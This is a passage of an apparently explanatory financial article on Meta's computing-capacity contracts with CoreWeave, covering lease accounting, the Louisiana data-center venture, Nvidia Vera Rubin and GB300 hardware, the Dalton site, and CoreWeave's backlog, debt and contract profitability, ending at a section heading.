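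Still, Meta could spread the cost of its own servers by borrowing. Li said in July that Meta was taking on more long-term debt to lower its cost of capital. Meta can borrow at far lower rates than CoreWeave, which has a junk credit rating. CoreWeave has to recover its interest costs from its customers, so if Meta only wanted to pay later, it would normally do better to borrow the money itself. CoreWeave can narrow the gap in rates with loans secured on its Meta contracts, but it also has to charge enough to make a profit.

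Renting may also appeal to Meta because rent for cloud services does not count as capital expenditure, the figure its investors watch most closely. 中财网 linked the weak performance of Meta's shares over the previous year to its repeated increases in capital expenditure, and reported that analysts at Deutsche Bank saw that spending as the main dispute about the stock. No Meta executive has given this accounting treatment as a reason for renting. Renting would also do little to hide the spending from investors, since the rent reduces reported profit and Meta publishes its commitments every quarter.

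Of Meta's $454.5 billion in purchase commitments, $121.4 billion falls due in 2027. Three months earlier, the 2027 figure was $81.7 billion, according to 金融界.

### How each choice appears in Meta's accounts

Meta accounts for rented services, leased buildings and purchased servers differently, even when they all help run the same AI model.

| Arrangement | Before delivery | Once in use | Capital expenditure? |
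|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | A figure in the notes to the accounts | An operating cost in each period | No |
| Operating lease | A figure in the notes | An asset and a matching debt on the balance sheet, with rent charged as a cost | No |
| Finance lease, which resembles a purchase on credit | A figure in the notes | An asset and a matching debt, with separate charges for wear and interest | Yes, as Meta repays the principal |
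| Equipment Meta buys | A figure in the notes | An asset whose cost Meta spreads over its useful life | Yes, when Meta pays |

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a given day. A contract for future services stays off it because the supplier has not yet provided them. Sean explains that the same reasoning applies to a server that Meta has ordered but not received.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose Meta can buy a group of servers for $600 million and use them for six years, with running costs of $30 million a year. It could instead rent the same capacity, including power and staff, for $150 million a year.

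If Meta buys the servers, it spends $630 million in the first year and $30 million in each of the next five, or $780 million altogether. But it spreads the servers' $600 million price over six years as depreciation, so it reports a cost of $130 million each year, made up of $100 million of depreciation and $30 million of running costs.

If Meta rents, both its cash payments and its reported costs are $150 million a year, for a total of $900 million. Renting leaves Meta with $480 million more cash at the end of the first year but lowers its reported profit by $20 million every year. It also lowers Meta's capital expenditure by $600 million, although Meta uses the same machines.

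Under American accounting rules, a contract includes a lease, whatever its title, if the customer controls particular equipment, meaning it receives nearly all the benefit from the equipment and decides how to use it. CoreWeave dedicates machines to Meta, so a contract for "cloud computing capacity" could include a lease unless CoreWeave can freely swap the machines for others.

Meta's statements suggest that it accounts for most of its rented cloud capacity as a service. It lists outside cloud services among its purchase commitments rather than its leases, and when Li explained in July and October why infrastructure costs had risen, she listed spending on outside clouds separately from depreciation. The published totals do not show how Meta accounts for its CoreWeave capacity.

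Meta has promised to pay very large sums, but it will owe most of them only if its suppliers deliver. A borrower, by contrast, has already received the money it owes. This difference matters when people describe such commitments as hidden debt. The strategist Larry McDonald put Meta's off-balance-sheet financing at about $600 billion, up from $35 billion, according to 金融界. The word "financing" fits some of the leases better, particularly the one in Louisiana.

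### The Louisiana venture

The Louisiana campus is financed differently from both the CoreWeave deal and an ordinary Meta data center. In October 2025, Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The funds own 80% and Meta 20%. The venture is to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and on long-lived equipment for power, cooling and network connections. Investors supplied most of the money by buying bonds.

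Meta manages the construction and will rent the finished campus from the venture. Its first lease lasts only four years, but Meta can extend it. Meta supplies the servers itself, so it still chooses the chips and bears the risk that they will lose value.

A four-year lease would normally worry lenders financing a building meant to last for decades. If Meta left in 2033, the investors would own an enormous data center in rural Louisiana that few other companies could use. Meta therefore guaranteed the campus's residual value for the first 16 years of operation, promising to make up part of the loss if the campus turns out to be worth too little.

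In a hypothetical example, the guarantee sets a value of $20 billion at the time Meta decides to leave, and the campus is then worth $13 billion. Meta would owe the venture up to $7 billion if the guarantee's conditions were met. If the campus were worth $22 billion, Meta would owe nothing. The bondholders could accept such a short lease because they depend on Meta's credit even if Meta moves out.

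Meta concluded that it does not control the venture, so the venture's debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet. The lease will appear there once it begins, but normally only for the years Meta must pay for or is reasonably certain to use. Meta has to include a payment under the guarantee in its lease liability only if it will probably have to make one. The balance sheet could therefore omit most of what Meta stands to lose if it abandons the campus.

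| | CoreWeave deal | Louisiana venture |
|---|---|---|
| What Meta rents | Working computing systems | A building with power and cooling |
| Who buys the chips | CoreWeave | Meta |
| Length of the firm commitment | Until 2032 | Four years from the start of the lease |
| Who loses if the asset is worth little when Meta leaves | CoreWeave and its investors | Largely Meta, for the first 16 years |

Meta can leave the Louisiana data center early, but it may have to compensate the owners. Its CoreWeave deal commits it until 2032, after which it can leave regardless of what the machines are worth. That suits chips, which lose value quickly and predictably. A building might be useful for 30 years, so Meta had good reason to accept the risk of a fall in its value in return for cheaper finance.

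### Meta's plan to sell computing capacity

In July 2026, while Meta was still adding to its contracts, news emerged that it planned to sell spare computing capacity to other companies. This seemed odd because Meta had committed to so much outside capacity only months before. The plan also meant that one of CoreWeave's largest customers might become a competitor.

Zuckerberg confirmed the idea at the end of the month, listing "potentially selling compute directly" as one part of a wider business serving companies, along with paid access to Meta's AI models and automated agents for businesses. He expected much higher margins from selling the output of Meta's models than from renting out machines. He said it would be "foolish" to sell all the capacity for a short-term profit. According to 凤凰网, analysts asked several times whether Meta would develop a cloud business, but he revealed no specific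 plan.

By October, the emphasis had moved further toward selling AI services. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta had launched an enterprise platform under the executive CJ Desai. According to 东方财富网's translation, he said it could sell access to Meta's models, a coding tool called Muse Code and other business services. He left out the direct sale of computing capacity, which he had included in July.

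Meta may have bought too much capacity. Its commitments were growing much faster than its revenue, and unlike Microsoft, Amazon and Google, it had no established cloud business that could absorb a surplus. A company in that position might well try to calm its shareholders by talking about selling capacity. Li came close to offering that reassurance when she said the ability to sell capacity would give Meta "multiple pathways to generate returns on invested capital".

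Meta's later behavior makes a surplus in 2026 unlikely. From July through September, it added about $105 billion to its non-cancelable purchase commitments and about $77 billion to its leases that had not yet begun. During those months, it also launched a personal AI agent, also called Muse, in the United States and Canada. More than 10 million people set it up within about six weeks, but Meta held off on a worldwide launch because the agent needed so much computing power.

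Overbuying could still become a problem later. Most of Meta's commitments fall due after 2027, and Zuckerberg expects to make Muse use computing power more than ten times as efficiently within a year. If he succeeds and the number of users grows more slowly than that, Meta could have more computing capacity than it needs just as its large campuses open.

Being able to sell capacity would make Meta's rental contracts less risky. Suppose Meta pays $10 million a month for servers it no longer needs. If it could rent out equivalent capacity for $13 million a month, it would make a profit of $3 million. At $6 million, it would still recover 60% of the cost.

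Selling spare capacity protects Meta much better against its own failures than against a collapse of the whole market. If Meta's products failed while other AI companies thrived, it would have plenty of buyers. If demand for AI fell everywhere, Meta would be trying to sell at the same time as its competitors, and prices could drop far below what it had agreed to pay until 2032.

Meta would need CoreWeave's approval to sublet the rented machines, but it could probably get around much of that restriction by moving its own work onto them and selling the capacity this freed in its own data centers. Inference would be easier to move than a large training job.

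## The Nvidia systems and the data centers that supply the capacity

In April, CoreWeave promised to supply part of Meta's new capacity with some of the first Nvidia Vera Rubin systems, spread over several locations that it has not named. The best documented data center that CoreWeave is equipping for Meta is in Dalton, Georgia, and the machines there are GB300 systems, from Nvidia's previous generation.

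### What a Vera Rubin rack contains

The main Vera Rubin product, the NVL72, is a rack, or large cabinet, of chips that works as a single computer. According to Nvidia, it has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that feed work to the GPUs and run ordinary software. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of fast memory. Nvidia's NVLink switches connect every GPU in the rack to every other GPU. Separate network chips connect the rack to the rest of the data center at about a seventh of the NVLink speed per GPU.

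Nvidia's specifications do not include a power figure for a single rack. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from a server manufacturer, estimates 190 to 230 kilowatts or more, at least as much as 150 average American homes use. Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt data center has room for 40,000 GPUs, which works out to 180 kilowatts per rack. This figure is probably lower because it assumes a large site built to Nvidia's design.

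Fans cannot remove that much heat from one rack, so liquid has to carry it away from the chips. The liquid can enter the rack at up to 45°C, which Nvidia says is warm enough for outside air to cool it without refrigeration, saving water and power. But the building needs the right pipes and a very large power supply at each rack, so CoreWeave cannot install these machines in just any empty data center hall.

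### Why memory and links matter when a model answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the GPUs read the parts of the model they are using from memory. The arithmetic on each number is quick, so the GPUs often spend more time waiting for data than calculating. In those cases, memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read per second, limits how fast the answer appears.

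For example, suppose a GPU has to read 200 gigabytes of a model for every token. A GB300 GPU reads about 8 terabytes per second, so it could produce at most 40 tokens per second for one user. A Rubin GPU reads 19.2 terabytes per second, which raises the limit to 96.

In practice, each time a GPU reads the model from memory, it can use that reading for many users at once. But it keeps a separate record of each conversation, called a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text for every token. It can't share these caches between users, and they grow as the conversation gets longer. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026), a technical comparison, lists work with large caches as one of the main uses that benefit from faster memory. AI agents that read many documents and work through long tasks create a lot of this work.

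The links between GPUs matter because the largest models do not fit on one chip. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter. The operator has to divide it among several GPUs, which exchange results while they work on the same answer.

Many recent models also use a design called mixture of experts. They contain many smaller networks, the "experts", and send each token to only a few of them. This reduces computation, but the experts a token needs may be on different GPUs. The token's data must travel to those GPUs and back many times before the model can produce the next token. If the links are slow, expensive GPUs sit idle. A rack with 72 closely connected GPUs can keep this traffic off the slower network between racks.

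### How much better it is than GB300

A GB300 rack has the same number of GPUs and CPUs as a Vera Rubin rack. The figures below come from Nvidia's product pages for Vera Rubin, the DGX GB300 and the GB300 NVL72. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second.

| Per rack | GB300 | Vera Rubin | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 20 terabytes | 20.7 terabytes | About 4% |
| Memory bandwidth | Up to 576 terabytes per second | 1,400 terabytes per second | 2.4 times |
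| NVLink bandwidth | 130 terabytes per second | 216 terabytes per second | 1.7 times |
| Peak speed at low precision | 1,440 petaflops | 3,600 petaflops | 2.5 times |

The new rack has hardly any more GPU memory than the previous one but reads it much faster. It can also have up to 54 terabytes of slower CPU memory, about three times as much as before. This memory can hold the records of conversations waiting for a user's reply.

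Nvidia has lowered some of these figures since the launch. In January, Nvidia (2026) gave NVLink bandwidth as 260 terabytes per second, and chuanli11's comparison implied memory bandwidth of about 1,580 terabytes per second. By late November, the product page listed 216 and 1,400, respectively, with no explanation for the change. The improvement over GB300 is still large, but smaller than launch reports suggested.

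Nvidia's best-known claims are much bolder. It advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as before, at a tenth of the cost per token. On its product page, Nvidia compares against GB200, the generation before GB300. It lists the same memory bandwidth and NVLink bandwidth for both, but a third less GPU memory for GB200, so the advantage over GB300 is probably smaller.

According to Nvidia, CoreWeave also found a tenfold gain per megawatt over "Grace Blackwell" when it ran DeepSeek-R1 on its first Vera Rubin hardware. The name "Grace Blackwell" covers both GB200 and GB300. Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave and published the result as advertising, so an outside test would be more convincing.

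Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, rents Vera Rubin machines from CoreWeave. Running its own model on them, it measured up to 4.8 times the total token throughput of GB200, Patrizio (2026) reported in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*. In reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives scores, the gain in output was 3.8 times. These results are not per megawatt, and the gain per megawatt may well be lower because the new racks draw more power.

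The hardware figures alone cannot explain a tenfold gain. Nvidia's comparison is for "highly interactive" use, in which every user gets a very fast reply. Older racks can probably serve few users at that speed, which would make the gain look larger. For mixed everyday requests, Cognition's result seems a better guide to what Meta can expect, although it is also a best case.

Meta reserves capacity for a fixed fee, so it would receive most of the benefit of a faster machine once it had agreed on the price. A rack that produces more tokens lowers Meta's cost per answer without raising CoreWeave's revenue.

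### When the machines shipped

At the January launch, Nvidia promised that Vera Rubin products would be available from its partners in the second half of 2026. It named CoreWeave among the first cloud companies that would offer them, and Meta among the AI developers expected to use them.

CoreWeave had its first rack working by June 1, when it announced that it was the first AI cloud provider to test the complete system, which used Dell servers (CoreWeave, 2026). In July, Nvidia reported racks running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius. Cognition began using its cluster, a group of connected machines, in early September. CoreWeave announced on October 1 that Vera Rubin was available in its cloud.

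On November 17, Nvidia told investors that the NVL72 had shipped and that its product plans were on track. Vera Rubin earned $20 billion in revenue in its first quarter on sale, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). That was a little under a fifth of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the three months to October 25, so older systems and other products still made up most of its sales.

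Nvidia therefore met the broad date it had set in January, but its statements about production are confusing. It described Rubin as "in full production" at the launch, then wrote in July that Vera Rubin was "ramping into full production". The January statement probably referred to the chips, not to large numbers of finished racks. Neither statement shows whether a particular customer received its order on time.

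CoreWeave's announcements of working Vera Rubin machines do not mention Meta. The June release quotes the trading firm Jane Street as a future user, and the October announcement names Cognition as the first customer. Meta's absence may reflect timing, because its new capacity starts only in 2027. By then CoreWeave will have been renting Vera Rubin machines to other customers for several months, so Meta's share of the "initial deployments" may not be very early.

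CoreWeave mentions these machines in its press release but not in the body of its regulatory filing, so it is also unclear how firmly it has promised them. The private order form may specify the chips, as a customer paying for six years of computing would normally want.

### The data center in Dalton

CoreWeave operates the Dalton data center with Core Scientific. CoreWeave plans to install 59,688 GB300 GPUs there for Meta in three batches, which will fill 829 racks of 72. The site had 145 megawatts of power available in December 2026, with another 75 expected on January 1, 2027.

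Dalton uses GB300 systems, so it does not fulfill CoreWeave's promise to give Meta some of the first Vera Rubin systems. The choice is not surprising, because Vera Rubin had only just begun to ship in quantity. But Meta will still be using the Dalton machines in the early 2030s, when they will be several generations old.

The 145 megawatts already available may be enough for all 829 racks. Divided equally, it gives each rack about 175 kilowatts, nearly as much as Nvidia allows for a Vera Rubin rack, and GB300 racks need less. The extra 75 megawatts could then serve other equipment. Whether the 145 megawatts is enough depends on whether it also has to run the cooling.

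There is some evidence of other equipment. Proximo's *CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VII, LLC*, an entry in a database of infrastructure loans, lists Dalton as one of four sites for the $8.5 billion March loan, along with one in Chester, Virginia, and two buildings in Ellendale, North Dakota. Dalton also appears in the December loan, so the lenders may have financed different groups of machines in the same data center.

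Proximo assigns $2.13 billion to each site it prices. That figure is the loan divided by four, so it does not show how much equipment CoreWeave planned to put at each site. Proximo's entry does not mention Meta, but all four sites probably serve Meta, because Bloomberg reported that Meta contracts back the March loan.

Even so, the list does not show which data centers will serve Meta's new order, because the March loan may be based entirely on earlier orders. Meta's Vera Rubin machines could go into data centers that are not on the list.

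### Which Meta order Dalton serves

The Dalton contract lasts about 5.4 years. No public document appears to connect it to a particular order. If it ends on the same day as one of Meta's known orders, subtracting 5.4 years from that order's end date gives the contract's approximate start date.

| Possible source of the Dalton capacity | End date | Implied start of a 5.4-year contract |
|---|---|---|
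| September 2025 order | December 14, 2031 | Late July 2026 |
| Option exercised by Meta | April 10, 2032 | Mid-November 2026 |
| New order signed in March 2026 | December 20, 2032 | Late July 2027 |

The option fits best. Its implied start falls about two weeks before investors bought the Dalton loan, when the site already had most of its power. A start in July 2026 would be early for GPUs that CoreWeave was still raising money in December to buy. A start in July 2027 would leave a powered building idle for more than half a year, which CoreWeave would surely try to avoid.

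The type of chip also points to the option. The September order gave Meta access to GB300 systems, and the option probably belonged to that order, so it would naturally provide more of the same machines.

However, the March loan matures ten days before the optional capacity ends, which suggests that its lenders may already rely on payments from that capacity. CoreWeave would not normally pledge the same payments to the Dalton lenders as well. It could have divided the optional capacity between the two loans, or Dalton could serve an order that neither company has announced. The 5.4 years might also be an average for the three batches, which would make the calculation less precise than it looks.

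Dalton, the best documented Meta site, more likely than not serves the exercised option, which would make it part of the $21 billion commitment announced in April. This is an inference from dates and chip types, and the site may instead serve the September order, which is separate from the April deal.

### From a leased building to working capacity

CoreWeave leases many of its data centers from other companies, so it often can't install anything until a developer finishes the building, connects it to the grid and adds the electrical and cooling equipment. A shortage of transformers or a late grid connection can delay the whole project, even if the GPUs are ready. In November 2025, CoreWeave had $34 billion in future payments on leases that had not yet begun, according to *CoreWeave's earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue* (Gerut, 2025).

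CoreWeave also has to time its GPU purchases. GPUs bought long before the building is ready lose value in storage while CoreWeave pays interest on them, and buying too late leaves it paying rent for an empty hall. 金融界 reported that the money borrowed for Dalton will stay in a third-party escrow account until CoreWeave draws it to buy GPUs. The purchases can therefore follow the three batches, although the loan does not speed up Nvidia's deliveries.

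When the racks arrive, workers connect them to power, cooling pipes and the network. Nvidia removed the cables, hoses and fans from the trays that hold the chips in its Vera Rubin systems, and says this cuts the assembly of each tray from hours to one minute. That helps the server manufacturer, but it saves too little time to offset a delay of, for example, three months in finishing a building.

Several liquid-cooled racks share one cooling loop, so a leak or repair at one rack could force the others to stop. CoreWeave designed a valve system called Valvey to detect leaks and isolate a single rack while the others keep running. A second device, Racky, collects readings from each rack's power and cooling sensors in one place. CoreWeave has described both as ready for large-scale use, but its June announcement concerned only its first rack.

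CoreWeave then has to test the machines, first in each rack and then across the cluster, because one bad chip or connection can slow a task that runs on hundreds of GPUs. Cognition's cluster came into use about three months after CoreWeave announced its first working rack. Chen Goldberg, who leads product and engineering at CoreWeave, said the company wanted customers to bring new systems into production within days, according to Patrizio. That may be possible once CoreWeave has installed many of them, but the first large Vera Rubin cluster for Meta could take longer.

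Finally, Meta has to accept the capacity under the terms of its order, which are not public. CoreWeave may still earn nothing from a hall of running GPUs if the network is too slow or too many machines fail.

### The construction delay of November 2025

A delay at the first step can disrupt the rest, as CoreWeave has already experienced. In November 2025, Intrator told analysts that an outside data center developer was behind schedule. CoreWeave cut its forecasts for the year the same day, Gerut reported.

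| Forecast for 2025 | Before the delay | After the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.15–5.35 billion | $5.05–5.15 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $20–23 billion | $12–14 billion |

The midpoint of the revenue forecast fell by only $150 million, while the midpoint of the spending forecast fell by $8.5 billion. The difference makes sense if the late buildings were due to open near the end of the year. They would have earned little before December 31, but CoreWeave would have recorded heavy spending on the equipment inside them.

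The spending figure was smaller because the delay moved purchases, along with most of the lost revenue, into later periods. CoreWeave still needed the machines and expected its 2026 capital expenditure to be well over double the 2025 level.

The affected customer accepted a later delivery schedule and extended the contract's end date. Intrator said CoreWeave would therefore keep the contract's full value. The delay was probably the one that led CoreWeave to amend a loan at the end of December, in which case the customer was OpenAI, not Meta.

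The outcome is encouraging for CoreWeave because a customer that badly needed computing power preferred to wait. But that outcome depended on the customer's agreement, and Meta might be less willing to extend its new order beyond December 2032. A Vera Rubin rack that arrives a year late will be a year closer to being obsolete, and Meta's own large campuses should be open by then.

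## What the capacity costs CoreWeave and what it earns

Chief financial officer Nitin Agrawal told investors on CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that a typical five-year contract earns a strong return over its term, but that most of the costs come at the start. A good contract can therefore make CoreWeave's results look worse during the contract's first year or so.

### From the first purchase to the first bill

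CoreWeave's cash payments and its reported costs follow different timetables.

| Stage | What CoreWeave pays | What appears in its profit |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the equipment | Most of the project's total cost | Nothing yet |
| Taking over a leased building | Rent | Rent, even while the building stands empty |
| Running the service | Power, staff and maintenance | Revenue, running costs and depreciation |
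| Repaying the loan | Interest and principal | Interest only |

CoreWeave expects capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, almost three times its expected revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

CoreWeave pays out some of the cash after it records the spending. In the third quarter, it recorded $14.5 billion of capital expenditure but paid only $9.4 billion in cash for equipment, according to Global Data Center Hub's industry newsletter article *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). Much of the difference is probably equipment that CoreWeave has received but not yet paid for.

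CoreWeave starts paying rent when a landlord hands over a data center. Its leases last 12 to 15 years, according to an analysis cited by Cape Fear Advisors, while its long-term customer contracts last four or five years. CoreWeave will probably still be paying rent in the late 2030s on the data halls it uses for Meta, years after Meta's order ends.

Interest also starts early, but CoreWeave adds some of the interest on unfinished projects to their recorded cost. That part reduces profit later, as depreciation.

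These early costs weigh most on a company that is growing quickly from a small base. In the second quarter, CoreWeave added nearly 500 megawatts to the roughly 1,000 it was already running. Adding the same amount to September's 1,700 megawatts would have increased its capacity by less than a third. Intrator made this argument in August, when he predicted that profit margins would keep rising because each new site would be a smaller part of the whole. His argument holds as long as CoreWeave's new projects grow more slowly than the company does.

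### How the assumed life of a GPU changes profit

When CoreWeave went public in 2025, it depreciated its servers over six years.

Suppose CoreWeave buys servers for $60 million, rents them out for $25 million a year and spends $8 million a year running them. If it spreads the purchase price over six years, depreciation is $10 million a year and the servers make an annual profit of $7 million before interest. Over four years, depreciation is $15 million a year and the profit is $2 million. CoreWeave has the same cash either way. But if it uses six years and the servers are worthless after four, it has to report the remaining $20 million as a loss.

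The assumed life of the equipment greatly affects CoreWeave's results. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter shows depreciation and amortization of $1.15 billion, or 55% of revenue. If all of that came from equipment with a six-year life, a four-year life would have added about $570 million and increased the quarter's operating loss from $144 million to about $720 million. The actual effect would be somewhat smaller because part of the depreciation comes from other assets.

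Recent rental prices support the longer life. CoreWeave's managers said that Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper chips, which date from 2020 and 2022, rented for 30% to 50% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Customers still want the six-year-old Ampere chips, which is good evidence for a six-year life. However, those prices come from a severe shortage, and older chips would be the first to lose customers if supply caught up. Global Data Center Hub also points out that managers gave the figures on a call and did not publish a price index.

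Meta's contract makes CoreWeave less dependent on the assumption because Meta's payments continue until late 2032. By then, a server that enters service in January 2027 would be almost fully depreciated. One that enters service a year later would have about a sixth of its cost left to recover from another customer.

### The backlog and Meta's share of it

CoreWeave's backlog is contracted revenue it has not yet earned. It still has to deliver the services, and most of the money will go toward the cost of delivering them.

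Nearly all the backlog consists of remaining performance obligations, the price of services that customers have ordered but CoreWeave has not yet provided. At the end of September 2026, these came to $132.3 billion of the $132.5 billion backlog, according to *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026). CoreWeave has already subtracted its estimates of future service credits, revenue lost to late delivery, and reserved capacity that it may resell. The total therefore allows for some delays, though CoreWeave could have underestimated them.

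| Date | Backlog |
|---|---|
| End of September 2025 | About $56 billion |
| End of March 2026 | $99.4 billion |
| End of June 2026 | About $104 billion |
| End of September 2026 | $132.5 billion |

CoreWeave's backlog at the end of March almost certainly included Meta's $21 billion commitment, although CoreWeave announced it in April. Meta signed the order on the last day of March. In the second quarter, the backlog rose by less than $5 billion while CoreWeave earned $2.6 billion of revenue. New contracts therefore added only about $7 billion, unless large cancellations offset some of the additions.

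Growth picked up again in the summer. CoreWeave signed more than $25 billion of new commitments between the end of June and its August 11 results. The $104 billion it reported that day does not include them. It added about $32 billion over the whole third quarter.

Meta's $21 billion order equals about 16% of CoreWeave's September backlog. Adding all of Meta's September 2025 order raises the share to 27%, but CoreWeave had already delivered part of that order. Meta's share is probably between 16% and 27%, unless it has placed other orders that neither company has announced.

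How soon the backlog becomes revenue depends mainly on how fast CoreWeave opens new capacity. Its forecast for 2026 implies revenue of about $4.8 billion in the fourth quarter. If quarterly revenue stayed at that level, it would total about 29% of the September backlog within two years and 58% within four. Growth would raise both shares, but revenue from contracts CoreWeave has yet to sign would lower them because it wouldn't come from that backlog.

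Meta's $21 billion commitment follows a similar pattern. If it were spread evenly from January 2027 to December 2032, about $6 billion would fall due by September 2028 and $13 billion by September 2030. Less would fall due in the early years if the machines start in stages. CoreWeave's timetable for the contracts it held in June extended for 78 months, according to Sean's *Deferred Revenue, Explained* (2026). That takes it to December 2032, when Meta's new order ends.

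### Results for the first nine months of 2026

Between July and September, CoreWeave made its first operating profit in four quarters, but interest turned it into a large loss. The second-quarter revenue, interest and loss in the table come from Fortune (2026), and the free cash flow figures from Global Data Center Hub. Adjusted operating income leaves out share-based pay and some other costs.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
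|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.08 billion | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Adjusted operating income | $21 million | $128 million | $379 million |
| Net interest expense | $536 million | $640 million | $846 million |
| Net loss | $740 million | $626 million | $709 million |
| Free cash flow | −$4.7 billion | −$5.7 billion | −$7.5 billion |

Third-quarter revenue was 168% higher than a year earlier. Unadjusted operating income was $207 million, and interest expense was four times that amount.

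However, interest fell from 26% of revenue in the first quarter to 23% in the third. CoreWeave expects interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in the fourth quarter, and its forecasts imply adjusted operating income of $747 million to $847 million. That income would cover about 70% of the interest, up from 45% in the third quarter. At that rate of improvement, CoreWeave could break even in 2027, but it plans to keep borrowing.

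Intrator called the period "a breakout quarter", while an analyst quoted by Dina called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business". The results partly support both views, and higher prices explain much of the improvement. CoreWeave raised prices by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter. It then raised its revenue and profit forecasts but left its year-end forecast for active power, the capacity it has running, at just over 1,850 megawatts. Global Data Center Hub concluded that the higher forecasts came from price and the mix of contracts, and warned that prices driven up by scarcity don't last once supply catches up.

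The Meta order probably benefits little from these increases, because the two companies agreed on it in March. CoreWeave also told investors that contracts signed in the second quarter should have contribution margins (the share of revenue left after a contract's direct costs) 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those signed in recent quarters. Meta signed one day before the second quarter began, so its order is in the earlier, less profitable group.

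### How much CoreWeave owes

CoreWeave's balance sheet showed $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September 2026, more than double the $21.4 billion at the end of 2025. A lower total of about $43 billion also circulated in late 2026, but it is less well documented.

The lower figure, $42.7 billion, circulated in early December. Repayments are unlikely to explain the difference, since CoreWeave was still borrowing. It sold $4.2 billion of convertible notes during the third quarter, and subtracting those from the September total leaves almost exactly $42.7 billion. Whoever compiled the lower figure may have left the notes out, although the match could be a coincidence. Counting only the debts for which CoreWeave itself is liable gives $41.6 billion, which is further from the lower figure.

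Neither total includes rent. In March, CoreWeave had lease liabilities of about $10 billion for data centers and other property it already occupied. That figure excludes leases that had not yet begun.

The debt cost 7.9% a year on average, according to CoreWeave's managers. Cape Fear Advisors found in CoreWeave's third-quarter filing that the company also has to repay about $11 billion of principal in 2027. Those repayments will use a lot of cash but will not reduce its profit.

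### What the $21 billion might earn

CoreWeave has not disclosed what it charges Meta per megawatt or what the machines cost. Figures from the rest of its business allow a rough estimate.

Meta's $21 billion commitment runs for nearly six years from the start of 2027, but the machines will probably start in stages, and five years is a typical length for CoreWeave's long contracts. If Meta pays over five years, its spending averages $4.2 billion a year. In November, CoreWeave reportedly quoted $20 million to $25 million per megawatt a year for four- and five-year contracts. At those prices, $4.2 billion a year buys about 170 to 210 megawatts.

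**Equipment.** CoreWeave expected to end 2025 with just over 850 megawatts of active power, according to the brokerage Moomoo, and it expects just over 1,850 at the end of 2026. It is spending about $38 billion to add roughly 1,000 megawatts, or about $38 million per megawatt. The per-megawatt figure could be too high, because some of the money pays for capacity that will open in 2027, or too low, because CoreWeave bought some of the 2026 equipment in 2025.

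Spending at the Dalton data center provides a check on the equipment cost per megawatt. The loan for Dalton's GPUs is about $4.35 billion, and CoreWeave said in November that the loan would cover more than 90% of the spending, so the equipment should cost no more than $4.8 billion. If the equipment uses all 145 megawatts available in December, that comes to $30 million to $33 million per megawatt. Dalton uses older GB300 systems, so $38 million per megawatt seems reasonable for a contract that includes Vera Rubin. At that cost, CoreWeave would need $6.4 billion to $8 billion of equipment for Meta.

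CoreWeave's running costs were about $920 million in the first quarter of 2026, excluding depreciation, share-based pay, interest and tax. It had an average of about 925 megawatts running, so the annual rate was close to $4 million per megawatt. That includes power, rent and staff, as well as overheads that a single contract would barely increase.

The contract would be very profitable at the November price, but that price is probably too high for an order signed in March. The $8.5 billion March loan suggests a lower price. The loan finances up to 90% of the equipment's cost, which implies about $9.4 billion of equipment, and Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion reportedly back the loan. The equipment would then cost about half of what Meta pays. At that ratio, the $21 billion deal implies $10.4 billion of equipment, about 275 megawatts, and a price near $15 million per megawatt a year.

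The table compares the two prices, using the November range's midpoint of $22.5 million. It assumes that the equipment lasts six years and has no value afterward, and that CoreWeave borrows the full cost of the equipment at 7.9%.

| Per year, before tax | November price | Price implied by the March loan |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 187 megawatts | 275 megawatts |
| Total equipment cost | $7.1 billion | $10.4 billion |
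| Revenue | $4,200 million | $4,200 million |
| Depreciation | $1,180 million | $1,740 million |
| Running costs | $750 million | $1,100 million |
| Operating profit | $2,270 million | $1,360 million |
| Interest in the first full year | $560 million | $820 million |
| Profit after interest | $1,710 million | $540 million |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 41% | 13% |

The 13% margin is probably more accurate, because it is based on Meta's own contracts. It would rise over time as CoreWeave repaid the loan and the interest fell. Before interest, the contract would bring in about $3.1 billion of cash a year, enough to cover the cost of the equipment in a little under three and a half years.

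That leaves limited room for error at first. If the GPUs lasted five years instead of six, the first-year profit would fall from $540 million to about $190 million. If all the machines were in place but Meta had not yet accepted them, interest alone would cost CoreWeave nearly $70 million a month.

CoreWeave's existing business earns much less per megawatt than either price in the table. Its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $9 million a year per megawatt of active power. That average includes older chips, contracts signed when prices were lower, and probably some powered space not yet earning revenue. At that rate, new equipment costing $38 million per megawatt would lose money even before interest. Including first-year interest, it would need about $13 million a year per megawatt to break even.

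CoreWeave may also define a megawatt differently when it quotes prices than when it reports active power. If it quotes prices per megawatt used by the computers alone, but includes cooling in active power, the $9 million average understates what it earns per megawatt the computers use.

Renting to Meta also means turning down customers who would pay more. CoreWeave charges over $40 million per megawatt a year for short contracts, and Intrator said these earn "premium returns". But when a short contract ends, CoreWeave has to find a new customer with most of the equipment's cost still unpaid. Accepting a lower price from Meta for five or six years is reasonable if today's prices result from a temporary shortage.

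### Customers who pay in advance

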